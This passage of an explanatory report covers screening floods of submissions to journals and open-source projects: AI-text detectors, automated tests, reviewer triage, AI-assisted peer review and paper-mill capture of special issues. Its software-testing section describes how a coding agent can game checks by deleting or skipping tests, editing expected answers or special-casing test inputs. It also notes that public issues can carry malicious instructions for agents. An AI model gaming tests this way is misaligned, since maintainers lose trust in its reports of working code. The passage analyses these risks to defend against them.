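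The three journals that use the *BMJ* model don't tell authors about flags, because mills could use the information to change their templates. This secrecy is reasonable when a flag only leads to a check. But if an editor is about to reject a paper because of a flagged problem, such as a duplicated image, the author should have a chance to respond, since an honest author can correct a mistake only if told about it. The editor can describe the problem without revealing which tool found it.

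### Detecting AI-written text

The best commercial detectors now rarely mislabel human writing as machine-generated. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the June 2026 versions of three of them on 495 human passages, all written before ChatGPT's release, and on passages by three leading AI models. The models wrote some passages in response to a short prompt and others in the style of a particular author, after being given five samples of that author's work.

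| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed, short prompt | AI text missed, imitation | Missed, imitation of scientific writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

Free tools are often much worse. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that open-source detectors misjudged up to 78% of human text. They propose that institutions decide what rate of false accusations they will tolerate and compare detectors at that rate. Newer versions of Pangram have rarely misjudged human text. Version 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 older web pages, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), although it caught only 71% of AI text in languages other than English. Version 4.1 made no false accusations and caught 96.7% of fully AI-written documents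 in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026).

A detector's accuracy can fall sharply when a new AI model appears. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, each rewrite 4,000 abstracts published before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on rewrites by each company's earlier versions, then tested them on rewrites by its next version. Most detectors still caught over 85% of the rewrites, but those tested on GPT-5 caught only 26.6%, and those tested on Meta's Muse-Glimmer caught 3.8%. Detectors did worst where the new model's vocabulary differed most from its predecessors'. Retraining on the new model largely solved the problem, but a journal starts receiving a model's text before anyone has collected examples of it.

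They also tested Pangram's version 3.3.2, which wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 6.5% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. Its makers retired that version on 30 September 2026, and newer ones may do better, but the 79.8% miss rate shows why a benchmark result from last spring is a poor guide to this month's submissions. People can also disguise AI text deliberately. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), high Pangram scores largely disappeared after the text was rewritten again to seem human.

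Detectors therefore make few false accusations and miss a variable amount of AI text, which is a reasonable balance for a gatekeeper that forbids AI writing. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, restricted AI use in its 2026 position paper track and screened the submissions with Pangram. Of about 970 submissions, it rejected 178 (18.4%) without review and requested evidence of substantial human work for another 123. If people had written all the papers unaided, Pangram would have wrongly flagged about one, at the highest false-positive rate consistent with Nakajima and Mizuno's test (0.11%). Authors who had used AI to edit their own work were probably at more risk, and for them a request for evidence was fairer than a rejection.

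Most journals allow some use of AI, so accurately detecting AI writing is much less useful to them than to journals that ban it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions are fake, AI wrote all of the fakes, and one in five of the 900 honest authors also used it to write. A perfect detector would flag the 100 fakes and 180 honest papers, so nearly two-thirds of the papers it flagged would be legitimate.

### Which signals will last

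Any sign that a sender can easily find and remove will become less useful. The screener's list of tortured phrases is public, so a mill can search its own manuscripts for them. More importantly, a language model can rewrite a stolen passage fluently, so a mill no longer needs a crude paraphrasing program. Keeping the list current also requires several subject experts to read suspect articles, according to *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025). The phrases will remain useful for finding old fakes, which is most of what the screener does.

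Templates may become less useful for detection in the same way. In the cancer study, the number of flagged papers stopped growing after 2022. The researchers suggested that publishers might have begun to act against fakes, mills might have used AI to move to new templates, or the database might not yet have listed all recent papers. If mills had changed templates, the model would miss more fakes, and the lower share of flagged papers could look like a decline in fakes. Updating the model requires newly confirmed fakes, and most of those come from retractions, which can take years.

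Checks for reused images don't depend on a paper's wording. Gel blots, which biologists use to show that a sample contains a particular protein, are the images most often manipulated in retracted papers. But a paper mill can now generate a new picture instead of copying an old one, and Bik said that current tools have trouble recognising AI-made images, especially after a journal has compressed them. Image checks will therefore keep catching careless copying but miss more of the deliberate fraud.

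Some checks test whether a claim is true instead of judging how it looks. A program can check whether a cited paper exists, whether a genetic sequence matches the gene the authors name, or whether the microscope recorded in an image file is the one described in the paper. According to HighWire Press, the microscopes didn't match in 2% of 11,314 materials-science papers with electron-microscope images, and those papers were significantly more likely to contain analytical errors. Better prose doesn't help an author pass these tests. Mills can run the same checks before submitting, but getting more facts right takes more work than changing a few words.

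A paper mill can vary the wording of each paper, but its coordination is harder to hide. It sells many papers, so it has customers, contact addresses and citations to manage, and it often sends one manuscript to several journals. Investigators have linked 1,517 published papers in 380 journals to a mill called Tanu.pro. Springer received 8,432 submissions connected with it and published fewer than 80, according to HighWire Press. Only someone who can compare many submissions can see such links, so small journals depend on shared services such as the STM Integrity Hub. These comparisons don't help identify a person who submits a single AI-written paper independently.

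### Automated tests in software

Software projects can check a submission more directly by running it. A server builds the changed code and runs the project's tests, each of which gives the program an input and compares the result with the right answer. Other programs check for formatting errors, known security weaknesses or mismatched data types. The process may take minutes, and if the change fails, the contributor can fix it without using a reviewer's time. A failed test is also a fairer reason to flag a submission than a style score, because the contributor can see what went wrong.

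Tests are good at catching code that doesn't build, breaks an existing feature or calls a function that the AI invented. Maintainers gave build failures as one of their reasons for rejecting the slop requests that Raskin and colleagues collected. That sample contains only labelled requests, so it can't show how much slop the tests stop overall.

Good changes sometimes fail tests too. In a large project a few tests are "flaky", meaning that they occasionally fail for reasons unrelated to the change, such as a slow network. If a project has 2,000 tests and each fails at random once in 10,000 runs, about 18% of good changes will fail at least one. If the project runs the tests twice, about 3% will fail both times. A project that automatically closes requests when tests fail should therefore rerun the tests first.

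The bigger weakness is that tests check only what somebody thought to test. Suppose users report that a calendar program crashes when they import an event with no end time. An agent stops the crash by making the program skip such events. The code builds and every existing test passes, but people's appointments now vanish without warning. A maintainer, or perhaps an AI reviewer, might notice the problem.

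Many projects require a new test with every fix, and a program can confirm that the test fails on the old code and passes on the new code. This rules out tests that would pass regardless of the change. But in the calendar example, the agent could add a test that imports an event with no end time and checks only that the program doesn't crash. That test would fail before the change and pass after it, because the agent wrote both the fix and the test from the same misunderstanding. A maintainer's test that checked whether the event appears in the calendar would have caught the mistake. Automated tests are more useful if a maintainer writes down the expected behaviour when accepting an issue, before anyone submits code.

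A change can also pass by altering the tests. If new code breaks an existing test, an agent can repair the code, but it can also delete the test, mark it to be skipped, or change the expected answer to match the faulty result. Or it might write code that recognises the test's input and returns the right answer only for that input. Each can produce the same passing result as a real fix.

A project can guard against most of this by checking the proposed change with the tests from its main version of the code, along with the configuration files that decide which tests run. But honest changes often need new expected answers. If a project decides to send reminders after 14 days instead of 30, the old test will fail. When the old and new tests don't match, the project should therefore show a reviewer the altered tests before the rest of the change, rather than close the request. Code written to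 recognise particular inputs needs a different defence, such as extra tests with randomly generated inputs.

Tests also filter less well as agents improve. An agent can run a project's public tests on its own machine and revise its work until they pass, so more requests will already pass when they arrive. The tests still spare reviewers from checking the basics, but they no longer separate careful contributors from careless ones. Kraishan's reversal rates suggest that some faulty changes, from both people and agents, also get past human review.

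Running a stranger's code is risky because the code could steal passwords from the server or use the server to mine cryptocurrency. By default, GitHub therefore requires a maintainer to approve a new contributor's first test run. When hundreds of newcomers send one request each, a hurried maintainer may approve the runs without checking the code. A project can reduce the risk by running tests on a temporary machine that holds no passwords and has little network access.

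Before running the tests, a program can confirm that the issue linked to a pull request exists, that a maintainer has accepted it and that nobody else has an open pull request for it. These simple checks resemble the journals' checks for duplicates and false references, and they don't penalise contributors for their English. An AI-text detector would help much less, because pull request descriptions are usually too short to classify reliably and many projects accept AI-written code.

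Bug reports have no code to build, but a program can still check whether the function blamed in a report exists in the current version. If the sender supplies a reproducer, the program can run it on an isolated machine and record whether the software crashes. If it doesn't crash, the program can ask the sender for a correction before anyone on the team reads the report. A crash proves there is a fault, but a person still has to decide whether an attacker could use it.

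## Deciding which submissions get a reviewer's time

Limits and automatic checks remove some submissions before anyone reads them, but the rest can still need more time than reviewers have. Reviewers must then choose which submissions to read first, how long to spend on each, and which to close without a full review. Journal editors have always made these choices, but many software maintainers tried to review everything, and some have only recently stopped.

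### A backlog that kept growing

Early in 2026, the maintainers of DataFusion, the database query engine with a cap of three open pull requests, told the project's host, the Apache Software Foundation, that their guidelines "seem to be working well" and that they had seen fewer unreviewed "AI dumps". But by the summer the project had about 300 open pull requests, and by mid-October it had 500. The number of accounts sending their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October.

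In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Andrew Lamb (2026) describes one account that opened 12 pull requests in under three hours and several others that each sent them to more than 20 projects within 30 days. Lamb, who helps maintain DataFusion, thinks most of the people involved mean well, since a prompt such as "find and fix bugs in open source projects" isn't obviously harmful.

The maintainers introduced the cap and told contributors they would not accept requests from agents working without meaningful human oversight. A script now helps them find prolific authors who probably put little effort into each request. They close those requests if the author ignores review comments or replies with unedited agent output.

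They also changed where tests run. The foundation's shared machines used to test every contributor's changes, and on some autumn days a test waited more than seven hours to start. Most tests now run first in the contributor's own copy of the project, using that person's GitHub allowance, and the wait on the main project has fallen to minutes. The main project still runs the full tests just before a merge.

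Apache DataFusion's contributor guide describes another automatic step, for stalled requests. After 14 days without activity, a program turns a request back into a draft if the request fails tests, conflicts with newer code or leaves a reviewer's objections unanswered. The program posts a comment explaining why. It doesn't do this to requests that are only waiting for a reviewer, so contributors aren't penalized for the maintainers' delays. But after 60 days without activity a request gets a "stale" label, and a week later the program closes it unless somebody comments, which an agent is more likely than a busy person to do in time.

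On 1 December the number of open requests was still climbing. Moving the tests reduced the load on the machines, but the shortage of reviewers remained. The cap limits each account to three requests, but much of the growth came from new accounts, and 167 accounts are enough to fill a queue of 500. Nobody can tell whether the changes slowed the growth without a count of the requests opened and closed.

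Maintainers of Apache Airflow, which schedules data-processing jobs, had reached a similar point by June. In a discussion started by Jarek (2026), Amogh Desai wrote that the project's sorting of incoming requests seemed to be working, and that the remaining bottleneck was getting people to look at them once sorted.

### Matching review effort to author effort

Lamb used to follow the rule that maintainers owed a proper review to anyone who opened a request, because opening one took substantial effort and showed that the person cared about the project. Once there were too many requests to review this way, he found the work "deeply demotivating". He now tries to spend effort on a request in proportion to what its author put in.

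Maintainers can't see an author's effort, so they have to infer it from the author's behavior. A reviewer can start with a short request for clarification and spend more time only if the answer shows that the author understands the change. Lamb repeatedly asked one author to read the long comments in a patch and explain them in the author's own words. The patch shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another patch started with more than 1,200 changed lines that were hard to check, and the maintainers merged a version with 191.

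Reviewing each request separately can also hide a larger problem. Several authors sent DataFusion small patches for the same part of its query planner. Each patch handled one new kind of query but made other queries return wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and are working on a general design instead.

However, effort is an imperfect guide to value. A user who hits a bug and has an agent fix it in ten minutes has done little work but found a real problem. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a component that lets applications display a text terminal. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he estimates that about 80% of the requests he receives involve AI. He regards each request as evidence that a user ran into a problem, and if the author of an important fix disappears, he may finish it himself.

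This approach suits SwiftTerm better than DataFusion, where many requests seem to come from people who told an agent to look for something to fix. A request from someone who has never used the software doesn't show that a user needs the change. A maintainer can therefore learn more by asking how the author found the problem than by guessing how long the patch took to write.

### Who goes first

Whether an author uses the software is the first test in the order of priority that Lamb (2026) set out in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*:

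1. requests from people who use the software
2. requests from people who have contributed before
3. requests that other contributors have approved, especially those with permission to merge
4. requests from GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history on other projects.

One reviewer used to favour newcomers, because the project needed more programmers and teaching them was an investment. Now agents can write more code than anyone can review, and the stream of new requests often left longstanding contributors waiting weeks for his reviews.

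The ten reviewers in the earlier example can complete 20 full reviews a week. Suppose that 12 of their 45 weekly submissions come from known contributors and 33 from newcomers, and that nine in each group are sound. If the reviewers choose at random, they find eight sound submissions on average. If they take known contributors first and fill the remaining eight places with newcomers at random, they find about 11. But a newcomer's chance of getting a review falls from 44% to 24%.

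Newcomers would get fewer reviews if known contributors also used agents and submitted more. If known contributors sent 20 submissions a week, newcomers would get no reviews. Reserving five reviews a week for newcomers would then give the project about 2.4 fewer sound submissions a week, because a newcomer's submission is less likely to be sound. But it would keep the project open to people who might later become reviewers. Choosing those five submissions at random, with one entry per account, would remove the advantage of submitting first or most often.

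Lamb admits that his order creates a "chicken-and-egg problem" for people with no record, but is confident that motivated contributors will find a way. Nobody has yet measured whether they do. He also argues that newcomers lose less than they once did, because they can now learn programming faster from AI tools than from overworked maintainers. That may be true, but learning from an AI tool doesn't help a newcomer become known to the people who run the project.

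Newcomers can still gain priority in this order if they use DataFusion and describe a query that failed. The project also encourages contributors to review other requests while they wait for their own review, which helps them learn the code. Account age is a weaker test because an agent can use a person's ten-year-old account, and a keen student's account may be only a month old.

### Why maintainers closed slop requests

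Raskin and colleagues recorded the reasons maintainers gave for flagging or closing the slop requests in their collection. The table shows the most common reasons, plus build failures. One request can have several reasons. The last column leaves out Transformers and Click, the two projects with the most slop requests.

| Reason | All 76 projects | Without the two largest |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 439 | 100 |
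| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Change made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | 99 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 79 |
| Change had no value | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicated another open request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Did not fix the underlying problem | 64 | 56 |
| Failed to build | 42 | 40 |

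Raskin and colleagues write that most requests received no reason, but they counted only 439 such requests out of 1,779, or about a quarter. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the recorded reasons, including those given by bots, add up to 1,760, so at least 19 requests have no entry.

Transformers and Click account for 339 of the 439 silent closures. Maintainers there gave no reason for closing about 45% of slop requests, compared with about 10% at the other projects. They may have stopped explaining after closing hundreds of similar requests. The researchers point out that a project may also have a policy of not answering such requests, or may discuss them privately.

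A program can detect a build failure or a missing test, and often a duplicate. Only someone who knows the project can judge whether a change makes sense or is useful. The size of a request is little help in deciding which ones to review. The typical slop request had one commit (a saved set of changes) and two changed files, the same as the typical request in a large study of pull requests from before AI coding tools. Maintainers merged about 85% of those older requests, compared with fewer than 1% of the slop.

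Whether it is fair to close a request because of its author's profile depends on what the profile contains. A program at Transformers flags new accounts that have copied unusually many projects within 24 hours, which suggests an automated search for things to fix. *Limit open pull requests from users without write access* (geographika, 2026) quotes a mailing-list thread in which a maintainer of the mapping software MapServer proposed closing three requests from one account. Its profile described it as an agent on its first task, fixing issues in open-source projects. A new account alone is a much weaker reason to close a request, because every honest beginner has one.

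Closing requests under an AI policy can also lose good work. De Icaza sent the game engine Godot a small bug fix that his team had already used in production, and he disclosed how he had used AI. The project rejected it under its AI rules. He says his team has 60 to 80 other improvements, and that such rules lead teams like his to keep useful fixes in their private copies. Godot might have accepted the same fix from a contributor who hid the AI use.

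### Desk rejection, reasons and appeals

A journal editor who rejects a paper without sending it to reviewers saves two or three specialists the time of reading it. The author benefits too, because the decision may come within days instead of months, and the author can then submit the paper to another journal. But the author gets no specialist's opinion, and an editor who misjudges the paper may never find out.

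COPE has long advised journals to publish a procedure for appeals against editorial decisions. Many journals consider an appeal only if the author can identify a factual mistake or a conflict of interest, because otherwise most rejected authors could appeal. Editors often give only a brief reason for a desk rejection, such as that the paper falls outside the journal's subject or adds too little to earlier work. An editor who suspects a paper mill may say even less, to avoid helping the mill improve its next manuscript.

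Whether a rejection should come with reasons depends partly on how much work the sender did. Someone who submits a paper has usually spent months on it and may need it for a job, so rejecting it without explanation is hard to justify. Someone who spent a minute prompting an agent has a much weaker claim to an explanation. But a maintainer can't reliably tell that person from a beginner who spent a weekend on the change, and a short explanation treats both decently.

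Explanations also help people send better work next time. Django, a framework for building websites, automatically closes submissions that don't follow its guidelines and tells the author exactly what is wrong and how to fix it. Frank Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, says this has worked surprisingly well, though he gives no figures and sits on the project's steering council. He advises maintainers to explain that the flood is the reason for the rule and to be extra nice about it.

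Prepared explanations reduce the time maintainers spend explaining why they closed a request. If a project closes 27 requests a week and a maintainer spends five minutes explaining each decision, that takes two and a quarter hours, enough for one and a half full reviews. Choosing from a short list of prepared explanations might take 20 seconds a request, or nine minutes a week.

Appeals need not take much time either. Authors protested about 73 of the slop requests that Raskin and colleagues examined. If a second maintainer had spent 20 minutes on each, that would have taken about 24 hours, spread over two years and 76 projects. An open invitation to appeal would attract more appeals, and an agent can write an appeal as easily as a patch. A project could therefore allow one appeal per request and require new evidence, such as a test result. Some projects already come close to this. Electron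 lets authors resubmit if they think its program closed their request by mistake, and Refined GitHub, a browser extension, asks authors for a screenshot or video showing that they tested the change.

Authors can use evidence of this kind to answer a complaint about missing tests, but they can't easily use it to answer "looks AI-generated". An honest author can dispute or fix a specific fault, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist, but has nothing to correct when a maintainer closes a request only because it looks AI-generated.

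### AI feedback on human reviews

Reviewers can also use AI themselves. ICLR, a large AI conference, tested one cautious approach in late 2024. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews to receive comments from a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the system checked it for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the conference's organisers saw the suggestions, and the reviewer could ignore them. Each review cost about 50 cents to process.

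Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs. The pairs came only from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the average improvement across all reviews was smaller. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers in the feedback group and 30.8% for the control group, but that difference could be due to chance.

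The feedback improved reviews but did not make reviewing faster. Reviewers who revised their reviews added an average of 80 words, and authors wrote replies 6% longer when their reviewer had been in the feedback group. Such feedback suits a conference that has enough reviewers but whose organizers worry about careless reviews, though it would not have reduced DataFusion's backlog.

### An AI review for every paper

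AAAI, another large AI conference, went further after submissions for its 2026 meeting doubled to more than 30,000. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote one clearly labelled AI review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work, and it criticised and revised its own draft. Producing all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar a paper, which OpenAI paid as a sponsor.

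Each paper still had at least two human reviews, and the AI gave no score and made no recommendation. In a voluntary survey, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Respondents rated them above human reviews on six of nine measures, including finding technical errors. But they thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and somewhat more likely to contain technical errors of their own.

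Among reviewers and senior committee members, 46.6% said the AI had raised a concern that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed something a person would probably have caught. The most frequent complaint in written comments was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly.

The researchers also planted 783 errors in published papers. The full system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. The full system found 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. The researchers didn't measure how often it made false complaints. Both conferences used models that companies have since replaced. Newer models would probably find more errors, so the trials are better evidence of how reviewers respond to AI than of what AI can now do.

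AAAI's results are relevant to software because Lamb has a similar complaint about AI-written code. He often sees code that works but addresses the wrong problem or one no user has, or hides a symptom without fixing its cause. An AI reviewer that is good at finding errors but weak at judging importance would approve much of that code.

De Icaza's experience is more encouraging. He runs review tools from both Anthropic and OpenAI before reading a contributor's patch line by line, and says they routinely find design flaws that would take him hours to trace. He still decides what goes into the library, using his knowledge of its users to judge whether they need a change.

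### Agents that work through a backlog

Vercel, which makes the AI SDK described earlier, has automated much more of the process. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes a user's request for a way to block certain websites from an AI model's web searches. One agent classified the message as a feature request. A second wrote a small test to confirm that the feature was missing, then wrote a specification. A third wrote the code and tried it on a live search, and a fourth reviewed the result and rated its risks. Grammel read this evidence and the code before merging the change.

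Reviewers give riskier changes more attention. A correction to the documentation gets a glance, while a change to the functions that other programs call gets a deep review. Each agent works in an isolated environment with only the passwords it needs, because anyone can put malicious instructions in a public issue.

Open issues fell from 1,022 in late June to 844 in early August, a drop of about 17%, and open bugs fell by about a quarter. The agents closed more than 75% of the project's issues closed in July. The figures don't show how the backlog of almost 800 pull requests changed, how often the agents' work later proved faulty, or how many hours people spent supervising them. Vercel also sells the infrastructure that runs the agents.

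Astro, a framework for building websites, adds a useful step before any maintainer looks at a bug report. MacManus reports that Astro's agents reproduce the bug and suggest a fix, then ask the person who reported it to check the fix. That person wants the bug fixed and can see whether the fix works. A maintainer must still judge the agents' work at the end, so this saves reviewer time only if reading the agents' evidence is quicker than investigating the issue from scratch.

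### Approving because an agent did

Lamb has noticed maintainers approving pull requests seemingly because a coding agent had approved them, and he thinks this is lowering the quality of DataFusion's code. He now reads requests that others have approved before anyone merges them, and asks for changes more often. Relying on agents in this way also weakens his order of priority, which favours requests that other contributors have approved. If those approvals only repeat an agent's approval, they don't show that a person thought the change was a good idea.

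An example shows how much depends on the second check. Suppose 40 of 100 requests are faulty, and an agent approves 54 of the 60 sound ones and 12 of the 40 faulty ones. A person working alone catches two-thirds of faults.

| Who checks | Requests a person reads | Faulty changes merged |
|---|---|---|
| A person only | 100 | 13 |
| The agent, with a person approving whatever it approves | 0 | 12 |
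| The agent, then a person who checks what it approved | 66 | 4 |

Most of the benefit comes from combining the agent and the person, though busy maintainers may be tempted to rely on the agent alone because it performs about as well as the person. The last row assumes the person and the agent miss different things, which is unlikely if the reviewer reads the agent's favourable summary first. Two agents are even more likely to share a mistake if the same model wrote the code and reviewed it.

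The conference trials suggest ways to preserve a reviewer's independent opinion. At ICLR, reviewers wrote their own reviews before they saw AI comments. AAAI left scores out of its AI reviews, and only 13.8% of reviewers and committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, though others may have been influenced without noticing. A software project could ask a reviewer to write one sentence on why a change is needed before seeing the agent's verdict, and could refuse to count an agent's approval towards the number required for a merge.

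### What maintainers expect to adopt

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers, drew up 11 possible responses to the flood, and asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one. The researchers used the interviews to judge how much effort each response would take.

| Response | Likely or very likely to adopt | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter automated tests | 73% | Low |
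| Closing submissions with obvious warning signs unreviewed | 71% | Low |
| Proof that contributors understand their work | 67% | Medium |
| Disclosure of AI use | 63% | Low |
| Approval of a plan before review | 62% | Medium |
| An AI policy suited to the project's purpose | 60% | Medium |
| Flagging risky submissions by account age, size and similar signs | 58% | Medium |
| AI review as a first pass | 48% | High |
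| Judging the contributor's intent before the code | 43% | High |
| Verified identity or endorsement by a member | 39% | High |
| Wider triage, by rotating the job or involving the community | 34% | High |

The survey recorded intentions and didn't test whether any response works. Its respondents volunteered, so they may be more worried about AI than other maintainers. Support falls as the effort required rises, understandably, since maintainers are already short of time. But tighter tests, the most popular response, will be less effective against code that an agent has already revised until it passes.

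Opinion on AI review was divided, with 48% likely to adopt it and 39% unlikely. One interviewee said that language models are poor at detecting other language models' work. That is a reason not to use them to detect machine-generated code, but finding bugs doesn't require knowing who wrote the code.

Wider triage had the least support, although it is the only listed response that directly adds people to the work. It requires volunteers with enough time and knowledge to sort submissions, and someone to train them. Overloaded projects have few people to spare for training, and projects that give newcomers the lowest priority may find fewer volunteers in later years.

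## Keeping false reviewers and editors out

An organization that can't keep up with submissions usually recruits more people to judge them. Some publishers did this on a large scale, and their worst failures came through those recruits. Honest editors can handle a large volume of submissions. Springer, for example, published almost none of the thousands connected with the paper mill Tanu.pro. At Hindawi, however, mills supplied some of the editors and reviewers as well as the papers, and the publisher retracted more than 8,000 articles in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023).

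### How mills captured special issues

The white paper *Tackling publication manipulation at scale* (Flintoft, MacCallum and colleagues, 2023) describes how mills took over special issues at Hindawi, which Wiley had bought in 2021. A mill first needed a guest editor. It could invent a researcher, impersonate a real one or pay a willing academic, whose genuine university post helped hide a lack of expertise in the subject. The guest editor proposed an issue on a theme broad enough to cover many topics, and the mill submitted manuscripts that looked plausible to non-experts. Invented, impersonated or cooperating reviewers recommended the papers, the guest editor accepted them, and the mill charged the people listed as authors. Some of these people had genuine papers and paid only for faster publication.

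The guest editor chose the reviewers and decided whether to accept each paper, so a paper could pass peer review without any independent specialist reading it.

According to an anonymous tipster in Undark's *In a Tipster's Note, a View of Science Publishing's Achilles Heel* (2023), one alleged paper mill took bulk orders from researchers and then proposed special issues to dozens or even hundreds of journals, needing only a few to agree.

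Impostor editors existed before the recent flood of machine-generated submissions. Chemical Processing's *Identity theft strikes scientific journal* describes someone who posed as a French engineering professor, offered to edit a special issue of *Scientific World Journal* and reviewed three articles. The journal found out when the real professor contacted it about something else.

### Why journals handed over so much control

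A good guest editor knows the specialists in a new field and can persuade them to write. Guest editors also do work that a journal's own editors would otherwise do, so the journal can grow without recruiting more staff.

Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues (2024), in *The strain on scientific publishing*, found that Hindawi, Frontiers and MDPI, which charge authors for accepted papers, sharply increased their use of special issues between 2016 and 2022, by which time most of their articles appeared in them. BMC and PLOS also charge authors but did not make a similar shift, so fees alone don't explain it. At most publishers, special-issue papers were accepted faster than ordinary ones, and Hindawi and MDPI journals with more special-issue articles rejected fewer submissions. Weaker checking would produce both patterns, but invited papers may also fit the journal better and so be rejected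 less often.

Publishers recruited guest editors too. *What is wrong with MDPI* (2024), written by researchers who have edited special issues for MDPI, describes the company suggesting preliminary titles to make its invitations easier to accept.

A regular editor who lets nonsense through damages a journal they must keep running, while a guest editor leaves when the issue is finished. *'Special issue-ization' as a growth and revenue strategy* (2024) makes a similar argument after examining three journals owned by a large, long-established publisher. At a computing journal, guest-edited issues contained 74% of the papers but 429 of the 431 that the journal retracted. The retraction notices blamed a guest editor's manipulation of peer review. Retraction Watch had already exposed problems at two of the three journals, so these figures are weak evidence about special issues in general. The third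 journal had retracted nothing.

### A real account in the wrong hands

In November 2022 Dorothy Bishop, an Oxford psychologist, wrote to Hong Kong Polytechnic University about one of its PhD students, whom Hindawi listed as lead editor of two special issues. Bishop described the nearly 300 articles in those issues as "mostly meaningless gobbledegook". The university concluded that the student's master's supervisor from another university had used the student's Hindawi and university email accounts to run both issues, according to Retraction Watch's *Prof stole former student's identity to edit two journal special issues* (2023). The supervisor confirmed managing the accounts and said the student hadn't known about the editorial role. The student admitted sharing the passwords, and both said the student had received no money. The supervisor's motive remains unclear.

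The apparent editor had a real name, university address and academic affiliation. If Hindawi had sent a confirmation code to that address, the impostor would have received it. A video call or a message to the student's department would have been more likely to expose the deception.

Even after the exposure, Hindawi published another article handled by the supposed editor in March 2023, four months after Bishop's email, as Zhang (2023) points out in *Is Hindawi "well-positioned for revitalization?"*.

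Impostors can also use the name of someone a publisher already knows. Frontiers told a New Zealand meat scientist that someone had impersonated him as both an editor and a reviewer (Retraction Watch, *Food scientist impersonated as an editor and reviewer in Frontiers articles*, 2025). He really had co-edited a special issue for Frontiers in 2022, so his name would not have looked out of place.

### What gave the rings away

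A peer review ring is hard to detect from a single paper. Hindawi's investigation began in April 2022, when a chief editor raised concerns about one special issue. Staff then used new software that showed reviewer activity across all the company's journals. Retraction Watch reported that they found a few people who did a great many reviews, reviewers who finished extremely quickly, and passages repeated in different reviews. Later, the company identified guest editors who had each handled several retracted papers, and banned several hundred of them.

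In a case from COPE's *Life sciences* collection, three guest editors of three special issues used nine fake accounts to review manuscripts. Some papers had only fake reviewers, while others had both fake and real ones. The fake identities also appeared as authors on several submissions, presumably to make them look more credible.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. Moreno (2026) observes in *Peer Review at Capacity* that some honest people review a lot because editors keep returning to the same dependable colleagues. Worse, the outside services that recommend reviewers often rank them by how many reviews they have done, so a ring member's suspicious workload can make that person look like a good choice.

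Fast review is more suspicious when it makes no sense for the paper. Zhang describes an article on the Chinese Communist Party's political education that was submitted and peer reviewed in one day, for a special issue about artificial intelligence in healthcare. Uniform timing can be suspicious too, because some papers need a few corrections and others need months of new experiments. In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) found 111 overlapping blocks of at least ten papers with identical submission, revision and acceptance dates in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. They suggested that overloaded editors might be the cause, so such blocks are a reason to read the reviews but not proof of a ring.

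Outsiders can see publication dates, but usually only the publisher can see who reviewed what. In software projects, public pull requests normally show who approved a change, when, and with what comment, so anyone can notice that two accounts approve only each other's work, or that someone approved 2,000 new lines within a minute.

### Vetting people and their reviews

STM's *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024) surveyed 12 publishers about identity fraud. The abuses they considered most common and serious included authors suggesting fake reviewers, reviewers submitting fake reviews, and people applying to become guest editors. Their answers were informed guesses, since the survey didn't ask for data.

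STM distinguishes whether a real, identifiable person controls an account from whether that person is an honest researcher. A passport can establish only the first. A long publication record helps with the second, but only if it belongs to the person using the account. STM also argues that editors need more scrutiny than reviewers, because they make decisions and can affect many more papers.

Before the scandal, Hindawi checked guest editors' identity and expertise, partly through outside services. But Flintoft and colleagues found that members of the rings had established themselves in the databases publishers used for those checks. Wiley now examines a proposed guest editor's identity, research experience, publication history and any signs of past misconduct before approving an issue. It has published no figures on how many bad proposals this stops.

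University email addresses offer limited protection. In STM's survey, fake personal addresses were the most common method of identity fraud, and stolen university addresses came eighth out of ten. But Retraction Watch's *'Confusing and frankly, disturbing'* describes an investigation of 94 fake reviewer profiles on OpenReview, which many AI conferences use. All but two had working addresses at reputable universities. Impostors probably use whatever kind of address will pass a platform's checks.

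A journal can protect itself better by choosing at least one reviewer for each paper independently. Suppose a captured issue contains 60 fake papers, an honest reviewer spots a fake 70% of the time, and one objection is enough to stop a paper. One honest reviewer per paper would then stop 42 of the fakes on average.

| Who chooses the two reviewers | Fake papers accepted |
|---|---|
| The guest editor chooses both | 60 |
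| The journal chooses one | 18 |
| The journal chooses both | about 5 |

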